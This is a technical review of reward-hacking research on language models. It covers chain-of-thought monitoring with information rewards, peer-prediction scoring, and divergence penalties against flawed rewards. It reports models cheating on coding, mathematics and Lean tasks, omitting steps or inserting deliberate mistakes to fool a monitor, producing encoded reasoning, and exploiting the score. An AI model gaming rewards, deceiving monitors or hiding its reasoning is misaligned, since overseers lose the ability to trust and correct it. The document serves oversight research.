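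Anwar and colleagues then divide the score by the output's length, multiply it by a constant a, and cap it at b.

### Whether the cap helps or hurts

Suppose an output is more likely after its own reasoning than after each of the other 15, always by the same number of nats. The score before scaling is then as follows.

| Advantage of its own reasoning (nats) | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
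| 3 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.77 |

The cap therefore makes the score less informative about detailed reasoning. A plan that only distinguishes one program from 15 others scores almost as high as one that specifies every line. A group of 256 rollouts would raise the cap only to 5.55 nats but require 65,536 evaluations per prompt instead of 256.

The cap also limits how much the model can gain by raising its information score. Once all 16 rollouts score near 2.77, their unscaled scores barely differ, and the other rewards determine what the model learns. A rollout also can't make up for a failed task with an extremely high information score.

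Dividing by length weakens this protection. At the cap, a 50-token program scores 0.055 per token and a 100-token program 0.028, so the model still gains by writing shorter programs. The cutoff b removes most of this incentive because the reward stops rising there, which in the main experiments was at 0.025 nats per token for coding and 0.033 for the other two tasks. The average estimates at the end of training were 0.030 for coding and 0.059 and 0.069 for the others, so many rollouts had probably reached the maximum reward. But for coding outputs longer than 111 tokens, ln 16 is the tighter limit.

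Low scores have no corresponding limit. If an output is 20 nats less likely after its own reasoning than on average across the group, it scores −20. This can usefully penalise an output that contradicts its reasoning, but one such rollout can dominate its group's average.

The experiments suggest that limiting the reward helps more than it hurts. When Anwar and colleagues set b too high for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, its reasoning became very simple and many of its outputs contained no usable code. When they set b too low, the model kept cheating. The right scale also varied between models. One model's information estimates were almost 100 times lower than the others', and it needed a much larger a.

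### Results on three tasks

Each of the main tasks gave the model an easy way to cheat:

- In coding, the model saw two tests and could write a program that passed only those. A third, hidden test checked for a general solution.
- In mathematics, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the prompt hinted at this.
- In formalisation, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It got the reward if the result compiled, even if it had replaced the statement with something trivial.

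The policy and the monitor were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The table compares five rewards. "Monitor" means the model also got a reward when the monitor judged its reasoning honest, and "labels" means it got a reward when the monitor's verdict matched the truth. "Correctness" rewards only genuinely correct outputs. Results are averages over three training runs, or two for formalisation.

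| Task | Reward | Information estimate | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 0.002 | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Coding | Task + monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Coding | Task + monitor + information | 0.030 | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Coding | Task + monitor + labels | 0.016 | 94% | 5% | 79% |
| Coding | Correctness | 0.015 | 92% | 7% | 78% |
| Mathematics | Task | −0.116 | 32% | 99% | 1% |
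| Mathematics | Task + monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% | 1% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + information | 0.069 | 94% | 1% | 19% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + labels | −0.010 | 94% | 1% | 26% |
| Mathematics | Correctness | −0.011 | 90% | 3% | 24% |
| Formalisation | Task | 0.019 | 16% | 85% | 14% |
| Formalisation | Task + monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Formalisation | Task + monitor + information | 0.059 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
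| Formalisation | Task + monitor + labels | 0.018 | 81% | 6% | 32% |
| Formalisation | Correctness | 0.019 | 79% | 7% | 34% |

The information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three tasks without using any labels. Adding it to the monitor reward also reduced cheating on formalisation by a different model, Gemma-4-12B, from 98% to 18%. However, on every task, models trained with the information reward gave fewer correct answers than models trained on correctness.

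The monitors' high accuracy mostly reflects how rarely the model cheated, and it is weak evidence of whether they would catch the cheating that remained. In mathematics, the model trained with the information reward cheated only 1.3% of the time, so a monitor that always answered "honest" would have been right 98.7% of the time, compared with 94% for the actual monitor. In coding, always answering "honest" would have been right 88% of the time, compared with 89% for the actual monitor.

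Ratings by another language model give better evidence that the reasoning improved. The model rated how fully the reasoning explained the output, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with the monitor reward alone, the information reward raised this rating from 1.7 to 2.6 in coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 in formalisation. In mathematics, the rating stayed at about 3.3.

The information estimate is a poor guide to monitor accuracy when comparing models trained with different rewards. In formalisation, adding the monitor reward to the task reward slightly raised the estimate, but accuracy fell from 16% to 1%. The model trained with labels had a lower estimate than both of those models and an accuracy of 81%.

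The negative estimates in mathematics also point to a measurement error. Even after dividing by length, this estimator cannot average below zero if it uses the same probabilities that generated the outputs, so the probabilities must have differed. Anwar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, and computed probabilities on a separate server. Either could explain the difference.

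### Information about one attribute or the whole output

An overseer usually cares about one attribute of the output, such as whether the model cheated. The reasoning can contain at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about a yes/no attribute, which is well below the cap for 16 rollouts. Estimating this information also takes relatively few samples. If a monitor is right 80% of the time about an attribute that is equally likely to be present or absent, its verdict carries 0.193 nats, and 1,000 labelled rollouts are enough to estimate this with a standard error of about 0.02 nats. But this requires labels, which are hard to get for the tasks that most need oversight.

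Information about the whole output needs no labels, but it can easily exceed 2.77 nats, so the estimator saturates. Both quantities are related by

information about the output = information about the attribute + information about the rest of the output,

where the last term is what the reasoning reveals about the output once the attribute is known. All three terms are for a given prompt. A high total is therefore not sufficient. The reasoning could specify a program's variable names and layout in detail and reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

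The reasoning's information about the attribute limits how much it can help a monitor. The best possible monitor guesses the more probable value of the attribute, whether it reads only the prompt or also the reasoning. Reading the reasoning can raise the probability of the best guess by at most the total variation between the attribute's distributions with and without the reasoning. The average gain in accuracy is therefore at most the TV information, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(I/2), where I is the Shannon information in nats.

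Anwar and colleagues give the looser bound √(2I), because they use the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation. In the example with 80% accuracy, reading the reasoning improves accuracy by 0.30, while the tighter bound on this gain is 0.31 and theirs is 0.62. The gain for a yes/no attribute cannot exceed 0.50, so their bound is informative only when the mutual information is below 0.125 nats.

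They also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. For an attribute that is equally likely to be present or absent given the prompt, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.08 nats, 90% takes 0.37 and 99% takes 0.64.

These bounds describe an ideal monitor. A real one can do worse because it misinterprets the reasoning or uses the wrong criterion for cheating. Rewarding the model when a real monitor is right, as the labels reward does, addresses both problems but doesn't maximise information. In mathematics, the model trained this way cheated 0.65% of the time, so its reasoning could carry at most 0.04 nats of information about whether it was cheating.

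Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds to the reasoning, an ideal monitor cannot get worse at predicting any attribute. They acknowledge that training may also delete useful parts of the reasoning.

### Information that helps nobody

In peer prediction, the data processing inequality protects the score because a model controls only its own report and can't create information about a peer's report. Here the model writes both the reasoning and the output, so it can create any amount of information between them. Suppose it picks one of 1,000 variable names at random, mentions the name in its reasoning and uses it in its program. The other 15 pieces of reasoning will rarely mention the same name, so the score averages about 2.76 nats, almost the maximum. The estimate is correct, but the information is useless to a monitor.

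Copying the output into the reasoning can have a similar effect. In formalisation, the reasoning contained the entire output in 53% of rollouts from the model trained with the information reward, compared with 0% from the model trained on correctness. Much of this copying seems to have been drafting, since the model sometimes revised the copied version before finishing. Copying doesn't explain the gains in monitor accuracy, because accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the three tasks when Anwar and colleagues removed all copied passages.

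They also trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions with prompts that told it about the reward.

| Prompt | Information estimate | Reasoning that repeats the answer at least twice | Openly tries to exploit the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.051 | 4% | 0.1% |
| Says that predictable answers earn reward | 0.064 | 55% | 0.9% |
| Describes the estimator and how to exploit it | 0.058 | 26% | 1.1% |

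The paper concludes that exploitation made no meaningful difference to the average estimate. But the first of these hints raised that estimate by 26%, and the model repeated its answer far more often. Outputs did not become noticeably more varied, so there was no sign that the model had learned the trick with random names. These runs lasted only 500 steps, and a model that is more capable or trained for longer might learn it.

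A fourth task tested whether the model would hide its reasoning in a private code. The model had to solve simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model did this by leaving out steps. With the reward, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor in one of five runs. In three others, it left out some steps and added deliberate mistakes that it ignored in its answer. In the fifth, it produced heavily encoded reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest information estimate, although the model failed at the equations.

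The reward can't discourage private codes because it uses the model's own probabilities, and the model may be able to decode its own code. An overseer could compute the score with the monitor's probabilities instead. Encoded reasoning would then score low, but if the monitor is weak, honest reasoning that it can't follow might also score too low.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

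Qiu and colleagues reward a model for helping to predict other models' answers, which avoids the problem of one model writing both sides. To test this as a training method, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers.

Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in subjects from mathematics to law. The expert model had only 135 million parameters, and each score came from this expert and three peers. Before predicting an answer, the expert saw three earlier questions with answers from the same two participants, so it could learn how their answers were related.

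Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy. The training used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Choosing the pairs by score also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge to choose them.

Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score withstands optimisation, but the test was mild. They chose all the pairs before training began, so training could not exploit new weaknesses in the score as the model changed. Using pairs also discards the size of the difference between the two scores. An empty template that inflates the score by 50 nats would still win its comparison, but it would count no more than an answer that wins by one nat.

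Their theory doesn't cover such a small group either. They prove that if participants and experts hold different beliefs, honesty is still nearly optimal when there are enough of both. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. If the constants that measure disagreement and dependence add up to 10 nats, and the overseer wants 95% confidence that dishonesty gains at most 1 nat, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts for questions with four options. Free text of up to 1,023 characters requires about 800,000 of each.

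The experiments found several failures:

- With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or three of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still generally won when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three.
- The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion.
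- Across mathematical topics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The correlation was only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

A small expert was therefore an advantage in these tests, but an overseer can't assume a score that works in mathematics also works in other subjects. Testing the score on a few hundred questions with known answers in each subject would reveal any correlation as bad as the one for general knowledge.

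### Using the score to set the size of an update

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score but doesn't reward the model for raising it. Three small models answer a mathematics question in random order, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer is treated as the group's combined answer. Each of the other two answers is scored by how much it raises the log-probability of the last answer, according to the model that wrote it. Each model then trains on its own answer, with a weight that falls as the score rises. The weight is 0.73 for a score of −3 nats, 0.50 for zero, 0.27 for 3 and 0.03 for 10.

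Training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely, so the method, as Feng and colleagues define it, most strongly reinforces the answers that carry the least information about the group's conclusion. They explain it instead as a way to correct answers that disagree with the group. The low weights on more informative answers may still help by limiting how much a model repeats what it already does well, and each model also learns from having seen the others' answers.

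After five passes through the questions, accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points on one set of problems, 2.2 on another and 4.3 on the third. The gain over ordinary self-training, in which each model learns only from its own answers, was less consistent. On multi-step arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 90.2% with the new method and 83.2% with self-training. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 57.5% and 57.3%, with standard deviations of about 3 points. The baselines also differ from the method in other ways besides the weights, so the results don't show how much the information score contributed.

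The models trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. Progress also slowed after the first few passes. On multi-step arithmetic, for example, Llama-3.2-1B rose to 60.1% on the fourth pass and fell to 58.7% on the fifth.

The idea assumes that a group's answer is usually better than any one model's, but Qwen alone beat a majority vote of these three models on all three sets of problems. On multi-step arithmetic before training, Qwen was right 86% of the time and the vote was right 73% of the time. The combined answer in this method comes from a model that reads the others' work, which may be more reliable than a vote, but weaker models can still mislead it.

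### When the peers make the same mistakes

Models that learn from similar data may make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than they would by chance. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that language model judges favour models similar to themselves.

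A reward based on agreement can then penalise a model for answering correctly. Suppose several peers answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally common. The model in training could learn to answer every question correctly or to make the same mistakes as some of its peers. Its score with each kind of peer is as follows.

| Model in training | Peer | Agreement | TV information | Shannon information (nats) |
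|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Any | 80% | 0.30 | 0.193 |
| Right 80% of the time | Independent mistakes | 68% | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| Right 80% of the time | Identical mistakes | 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The correct model scores higher if all the peers make independent mistakes, but a mistaken model can score higher if even a minority of peers share its mistakes. If a share s of the peers makes the same mistakes as the mistaken model, its average TV information is 0.18 + 0.32s, which exceeds the correct model's 0.30 when s is more than 37.5%. For Shannon information, the threshold is only about 20%, because perfect agreement counts for much more.

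Adding more peers helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that when a strong model learns from a weaker one, much of the gain comes from differences in the two models' knowledge. An overseer should therefore choose peers with different developers and training data where possible, and check how often they are wrong on the same questions.

This check requires only a set of questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 4%. With 500 questions, the standard error of this figure is about 0.9 percentage points, so an overlap of 8% would be easy to distinguish from 4%. The questions need to come from the field where the overseer plans to use the reward, since models that make different mistakes in mathematics may share misconceptions about law.

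### What to log during training

The overseer should log the information estimate before dividing by length or applying a cutoff, and compare it with ln K, the cap for groups of K rollouts. If most rollouts are within 0.1 nats of the cap, the score can no longer show whether the reasoning is becoming more or less informative. Occasionally scoring a few prompts with 256 rollouts would show whether there is more information above the usual cap. The share of rollouts that reach the cutoff, the output length, and the number of different outputs per prompt are also worth logging. A rising estimate may come from the division by length if outputs are getting shorter, or from random choices such as variable names if outputs are getting more varied.

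A second critic that never affects the reward can detect other kinds of exploitation. It could be a different language model that calculates the same score from its own probabilities. If the training model's estimate rises while the second model's falls, the reasoning may be turning into a private code. For a reward based on peers, the overseer can exclude a peer with a different training history from the reward and check whether agreement with it rises too.

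The overseer also needs some labelled rollouts to measure how often the monitor catches cheating and how often it wrongly flags honest reasoning. Combining the two into one accuracy figure hides failures when cheating is rare. At a cheating rate of 1.3%, a sample of 1,000 rollouts contains about 13 cases. If the monitor catches half of them, its estimated detection rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error is about 4 points. Adding known examples of cheating from earlier versions of the model takes less labelling, but the current model may cheat differently.

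Finally, the overseer should calculate uncertainty from the variation between groups. The 16 scores in a group share a prompt and the same 16 pieces of reasoning, so they are not independent samples. In the formalisation runs, each batch of 64 rollouts covered four prompts. If group averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error is 0.25 nats for the average of one batch and 0.025 nats for the average of 100 batches with different prompts. A change of 0.1 nats is therefore a reason to intervene when it occurs between two 100-batch averages, but not between two single batches.

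Variation within a group also matters, because the model learns nothing from a prompt if all 16 rewards are equal. If one rollout has a very low score, it can make the other 15 look good by comparison, whatever they contain. Logging the lowest score in each group, as well as the average, would show how often this happens.

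## Limiting a model's drift with a divergence penalty

A flawed reward does more damage the further training moves a model from the responses on which the developer tested that reward. Many developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. Training then maximises

(average reward) − β · (KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model),

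where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward may be an information score, an automatic check of the answer, or the output of a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model.

### Why KL is affordable here

The ln N ceiling applies when an overseer knows one of the distributions only from samples. A trainer, however, can compute the probability that the model in training and the reference model each give to any response, and can sample freely from the model in training. The trainer can therefore estimate the KL divergence by averaging ln(trained probability ÷ reference probability) over those samples.

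Suppose a response consists of 100 independent choices between two synonyms. The reference model picks each synonym half the time, and the trained model picks the first one 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model is 36.8 nats. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities has a standard deviation of 6.6 nats across the trained model's responses, so an estimate of the divergence from 100 responses has a standard error of 0.66 nats.

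Learning about the trained model from the reference model's responses takes far more samples. Importance sampling attempts this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that it takes about e^KL responses, provided the log ratio stays fairly close to its average. A typical response of the trained model is about e^KL times less likely under the reference model, so a smaller sample from the reference model will probably not contain one. In the example, e^KL is roughly 10^16 responses, although variation in the log ratio could change the number needed by a factor of several hundred.

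The usual variance calculation gives an even larger number, about 3 × 10^21 responses, because the variance depends on the chi-squared divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that 1 plus this divergence can exceed e^KL by any amount.

This matters in large training runs, where the model often learns from responses that a slightly older version of it wrote. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests monitoring the effective sample size, which is the number of responses divided by e^KL, where KL measures how far the responses' weights are from equal. If ten of 1,000 responses share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 10. This check can't detect important responses that are missing from the sample.

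### Estimating the penalty

Let r be a sampled response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained model. Three estimators of the divergence, called k1, k2 and k3, are in common use. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces k2 and k3 to a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. The table applies all three to a single choice between two synonyms, which the reference model makes at random, and gives each estimator's average and standard deviation for one sample.

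| Estimator | Formula | Trained model picks the first synonym 60% of the time (true KL 0.0201) | 90% of the time (true KL 0.368) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | 0.0201 ± 0.199 | 0.368 ± 0.659 |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | 0.0199 ± 0.004 | 0.285 ± 0.337 |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 0.0201 ± 0.005 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

The extra term in k3, r − 1, averages zero, so it leaves the estimate unbiased. It also cancels most of the noise when the models are close, but it can add noise when they are far apart, because r is very large for responses that the trained model now almost never gives.

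*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by using probabilities the models already compute. At each position in a sampled response, both models give a probability to every possible next token. The estimator calculates the exact KL divergence between these two distributions and sums the results over all positions. Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao–Blackwellisation. The estimator is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. In the example with 100 independent choices, it would give exactly 36.8 nats from a single response.

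Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small model that they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one response to each of 512 prompts, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator had the same average and a standard deviation of 0.11, so it needs about half as many responses as k1 for the same accuracy. The k3 estimator averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute this low average to numerical instability, but samples that miss the rare responses with a very large r would also lower it.

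They then trained 18 models using k1 to compute the penalty's effect and 18 using the Rao–Blackwellised version. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellised version.

### When a good estimate gives the wrong gradient

To apply the penalty, the trainer needs its gradient, which is how the penalty changes with each of the model's parameters. Tang and Munos show that differentiating a good estimate of the KL divergence can give the wrong gradient. The parameters affect the divergence by changing both how often the model gives each response and the log ratio for that response. If the trainer puts the estimate in the loss, the software differentiates it with the sampled responses held fixed, so it misses the change in how often they occur.

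The gradient of k1 averages zero, because a model can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k3 averages to the gradient of the reversed divergence, which is the KL divergence of the reference model from the trained one. The gradient of k2 is correct on average, even though k2 itself is biased.

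A trainer can also subtract the estimate from the reward. Training then makes a response less likely in proportion to its estimate, which gives the correct gradient for k1 but not for k3. The table shows the average gradient in the synonym example, measured as the change in the penalty per unit change in the first synonym's probability. The last column gives the training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which tested four of the options on language models.

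| Use of the estimate | Gradient at 60% | Gradient at 90% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 0.405 | 2.20 | stable |
| k2 in the loss (correct) | 0.405 | 2.20 | – |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in the loss | 0.417 | 4.44 | stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.011 | −2.25 | collapse |

The negative gradients in the bottom row mean that the "penalty" pushes the model away from the reference.

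With k3 in the loss, the penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model but hardly responds to new behaviour. Suppose the trained model gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference model gives one time in a trillion. The intended KL divergence is 0.22 nats, while the reversed divergence is 0.01 nats. The penalty on a model that has discovered a new way to exploit the reward would therefore be much smaller than the trainer intended.

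In text, changing one token affects everything that follows. A loss that sums separate penalties for each token leaves out this effect, even if each token's gradient is correct. Subtracting k1 for the whole response from the reward accounts for this effect.

These differences matter most when the drift is large. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct token-level gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, k3 barely reduced it, and gradients for whole responses reduced it fastest.

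### What training software does

GRPO, the method used in the previous section's chain-of-thought experiments, popularised k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues compared this with k1 in the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. With β at 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science tests with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%.

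They also trained models on responses from older versions, where none of the options gives a correct gradient. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. But when the responses came from the current model, a smaller β gave better results, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty. All these rewards checked answers against known solutions, so the experiments give little evidence of how well a penalty protects against a flawed reward.

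Open-source practice on KL penalties varied at the end of 2025. Shah and colleagues list settings for three training libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, that put k1 in the reward. A fourth, Prime-RL, seemed to have removed the KL term from its loss, and some researchers recommended training without a KL penalty to allow more exploration and save memory. An auditor who reads that a developer used a KL penalty with β = 0.05 should therefore ask which estimator the developer used, whether the estimate was in the reward or the loss, and how large the measured KL divergence was after training.

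### How far can the average error move?

A flawed reward can be written as the true value of an answer plus an error. The gain in true value from training is therefore the gain in reward minus the rise in average error. The trainer can observe the gain in reward, so an upper limit on the rise in average error guarantees a minimum gain in true value. If the trainer has measured the drift accurately, each of the three divergences provides such a limit under a different assumption about the errors.

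If the errors span a range of width R, total variation (TV) is enough to bound the rise in average error. Training moves a share TV of the probability from some answers to others, and each unit of probability moved changes the average error by at most R, so the average error rises by at most R · TV.

KL requires an assumption about how rare large errors are. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, among the reference model's answers, the average of e^(λ·(error − mean)) is at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. A bell curve with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly. The Donsker–Varadhan bound with T = λ · (error − mean) then gives

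KL ≥ λ · (rise in average error) − λ²σ²/2.

Setting λ to the rise divided by σ² turns this into a limit of σ√(2·KL) on the rise.

The chi-squared bound only requires the errors to have finite variance. The rise in average error equals the average of (t − 1) · (error − mean error) over the reference model's answers, where t is the trained model's probability of giving an answer divided by the reference model's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(chi-squared) times the standard deviation of the errors over those answers.

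A simple way to optimise a reward is to draw 16 answers from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. This multiplies an answer's probability density by t = 16u^15, where u is the share of the reference model's answers that have a lower reward. Integrating over u gives a TV of 0.78, a KL divergence of ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 256/31 − 1 = 7.26. The table compares the limits from these divergences with the actual rise when the reward is pure Gaussian noise.

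| Answers to choose from | Limit for bounded errors | Limit for sub-Gaussian errors | Limit for errors with finite variance | Actual rise for pure Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 of the range | 1.13σ | 1.13 standard deviations | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 0.78 of the range | 1.92σ | 2.69 standard deviations | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 0.99 of the range | 3.44σ | 22.3 standard deviations | 3.24σ |

The KL limit is only about 8% above the actual rise for 16 answers. The other limits are looser for Gaussian noise, but some errors reach them. For example, suppose 17% of the reference model's answers contain a flaw that adds one point to the reward, and every flawed answer outscores every sound one. The best of 16 then contains the flaw 95% of the time, so the flaw's average contribution to the reward rises by 0.78 points.

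If the reward rises by 2.5 points and the errors are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the true value of the best of 16 answers rises by at least 0.58 points. To estimate σ, the trainer needs some reference-model answers with known true values. With 1,000 such answers and errors that follow a bell curve, the estimate would be accurate to about 2%. But no sample can confirm that very large errors are as rare as the KL limit requires.

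### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when that assumption fails and the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its answers are no better than the reference model's. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

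The model's answer has an enormous error a small fraction of the time. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model. The table shows two ways to raise the average error by about 10.

| Error exceeds | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the trained model | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
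| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

Larger errors let the model use its trick less often. KL is the frequency of the trick multiplied by the logarithm of how much more frequent it has become. This logarithm grows too slowly to make up for the lower frequency, so KL falls. Total variation also falls, and it gives no limit here because the errors are unbounded. Chi-squared rises because it depends on the increase itself rather than its logarithm.

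The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. A trainer who samples 50,000 responses is very unlikely to see an answer with a probability of one in a billion, and training can't reinforce an answer it never samples. Training could still reach such an answer through a series of smaller changes.

Weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if the errors and the true values are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and if there is no limit to how good an answer can be. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of the true value.

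One study looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for random text roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's rewards for text written by a chatbot. It was unclear whether the larger model's rewards for random text were heavy-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found none that would raise the average reward much without a large divergence. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

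This is reassuring about these two models, but the evidence is indirect, because the tests measured rewards and the theorem concerns errors. A stronger search, or tests of a different kind of reward, might find larger values. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. For example, if rewards are capped at 5 points above the average, an answer that the model gives 1% of the time can add at most 0.05 points to the average.

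### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on the correlation ρ between the flawed reward and the true one among the reference model's answers. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages. The part of the flawed reward that ρ times the true reward doesn't explain has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Applying the chi-squared limit to this part gives

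true gain ≥ [reward gain − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared)] / ρ.

When a reward follows a bell curve, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a reward gain of 1.77 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66. Below a correlation of about 0.76, the formula guarantees no improvement. If the trainer also knew that the unexplained part followed a bell curve, the KL limit would guarantee an improvement for any correlation above 0.39. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, in which a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

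Laidlaw and colleagues also measure divergence between the two systems' distributions of states they reach and actions they take, rather than between their choices at each step. They do this because a small change in each action can add up to a large change in where a system ends up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for instance, slightly less insulin at each step led to dangerous glucose levels. For a chatbot that writes one response, comparing these distributions is the same as comparing the responses.

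The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
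| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

All the penalties prevented the disastrous results of training without one. In the glucose simulation, nearly all the further improvement came from including states, and chi-squared added little. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, so this is weak evidence. The chatbot's "true" reward was also just a larger reward model. Each row uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a trainer couldn't identify without measuring it.

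In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study training from a fixed set of human preferences. They prove that a reward model's error on a new model's answers is at most about √(1 + chi-squared) times its typical error on the reference model's answers. The bound follows from the same inequality. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty.

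The combined penalty limits how much training can favour any one answer. If rewards span a range R and R/β is 10, the best model under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. With the combined penalty, the factor is only about 11.

In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference model gives a decent answer half the time and, one time in 2,000, a bad answer that the reward model wrongly prefers. None of the 1,000 comparisons in the preference data happens to include the bad answer. With β = 0.072, the bad answer's probability rises to 50% under the KL penalty, but only to 0.4% under the combined penalty. Doubling β reduces the probability under the KL penalty to 3%, so a well-chosen KL penalty also works reasonably well here. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated example to argue that no choice of β is always enough.

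Chi-squared is harder to measure than KL, even with access to both models' probabilities. It equals the average of t over the trained model's responses, minus 1, and a few responses with a very large t can dominate that average. In the example with 100 synonym choices, estimating chi-squared to within 10% takes about 370,000 responses. Huang and colleagues build the penalty into the training formula, so they never have to estimate chi-squared itself. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to estimate the ratio for states and actions, which adds an error that their guarantee doesn't cover.

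### Penalising drift inside the reward model

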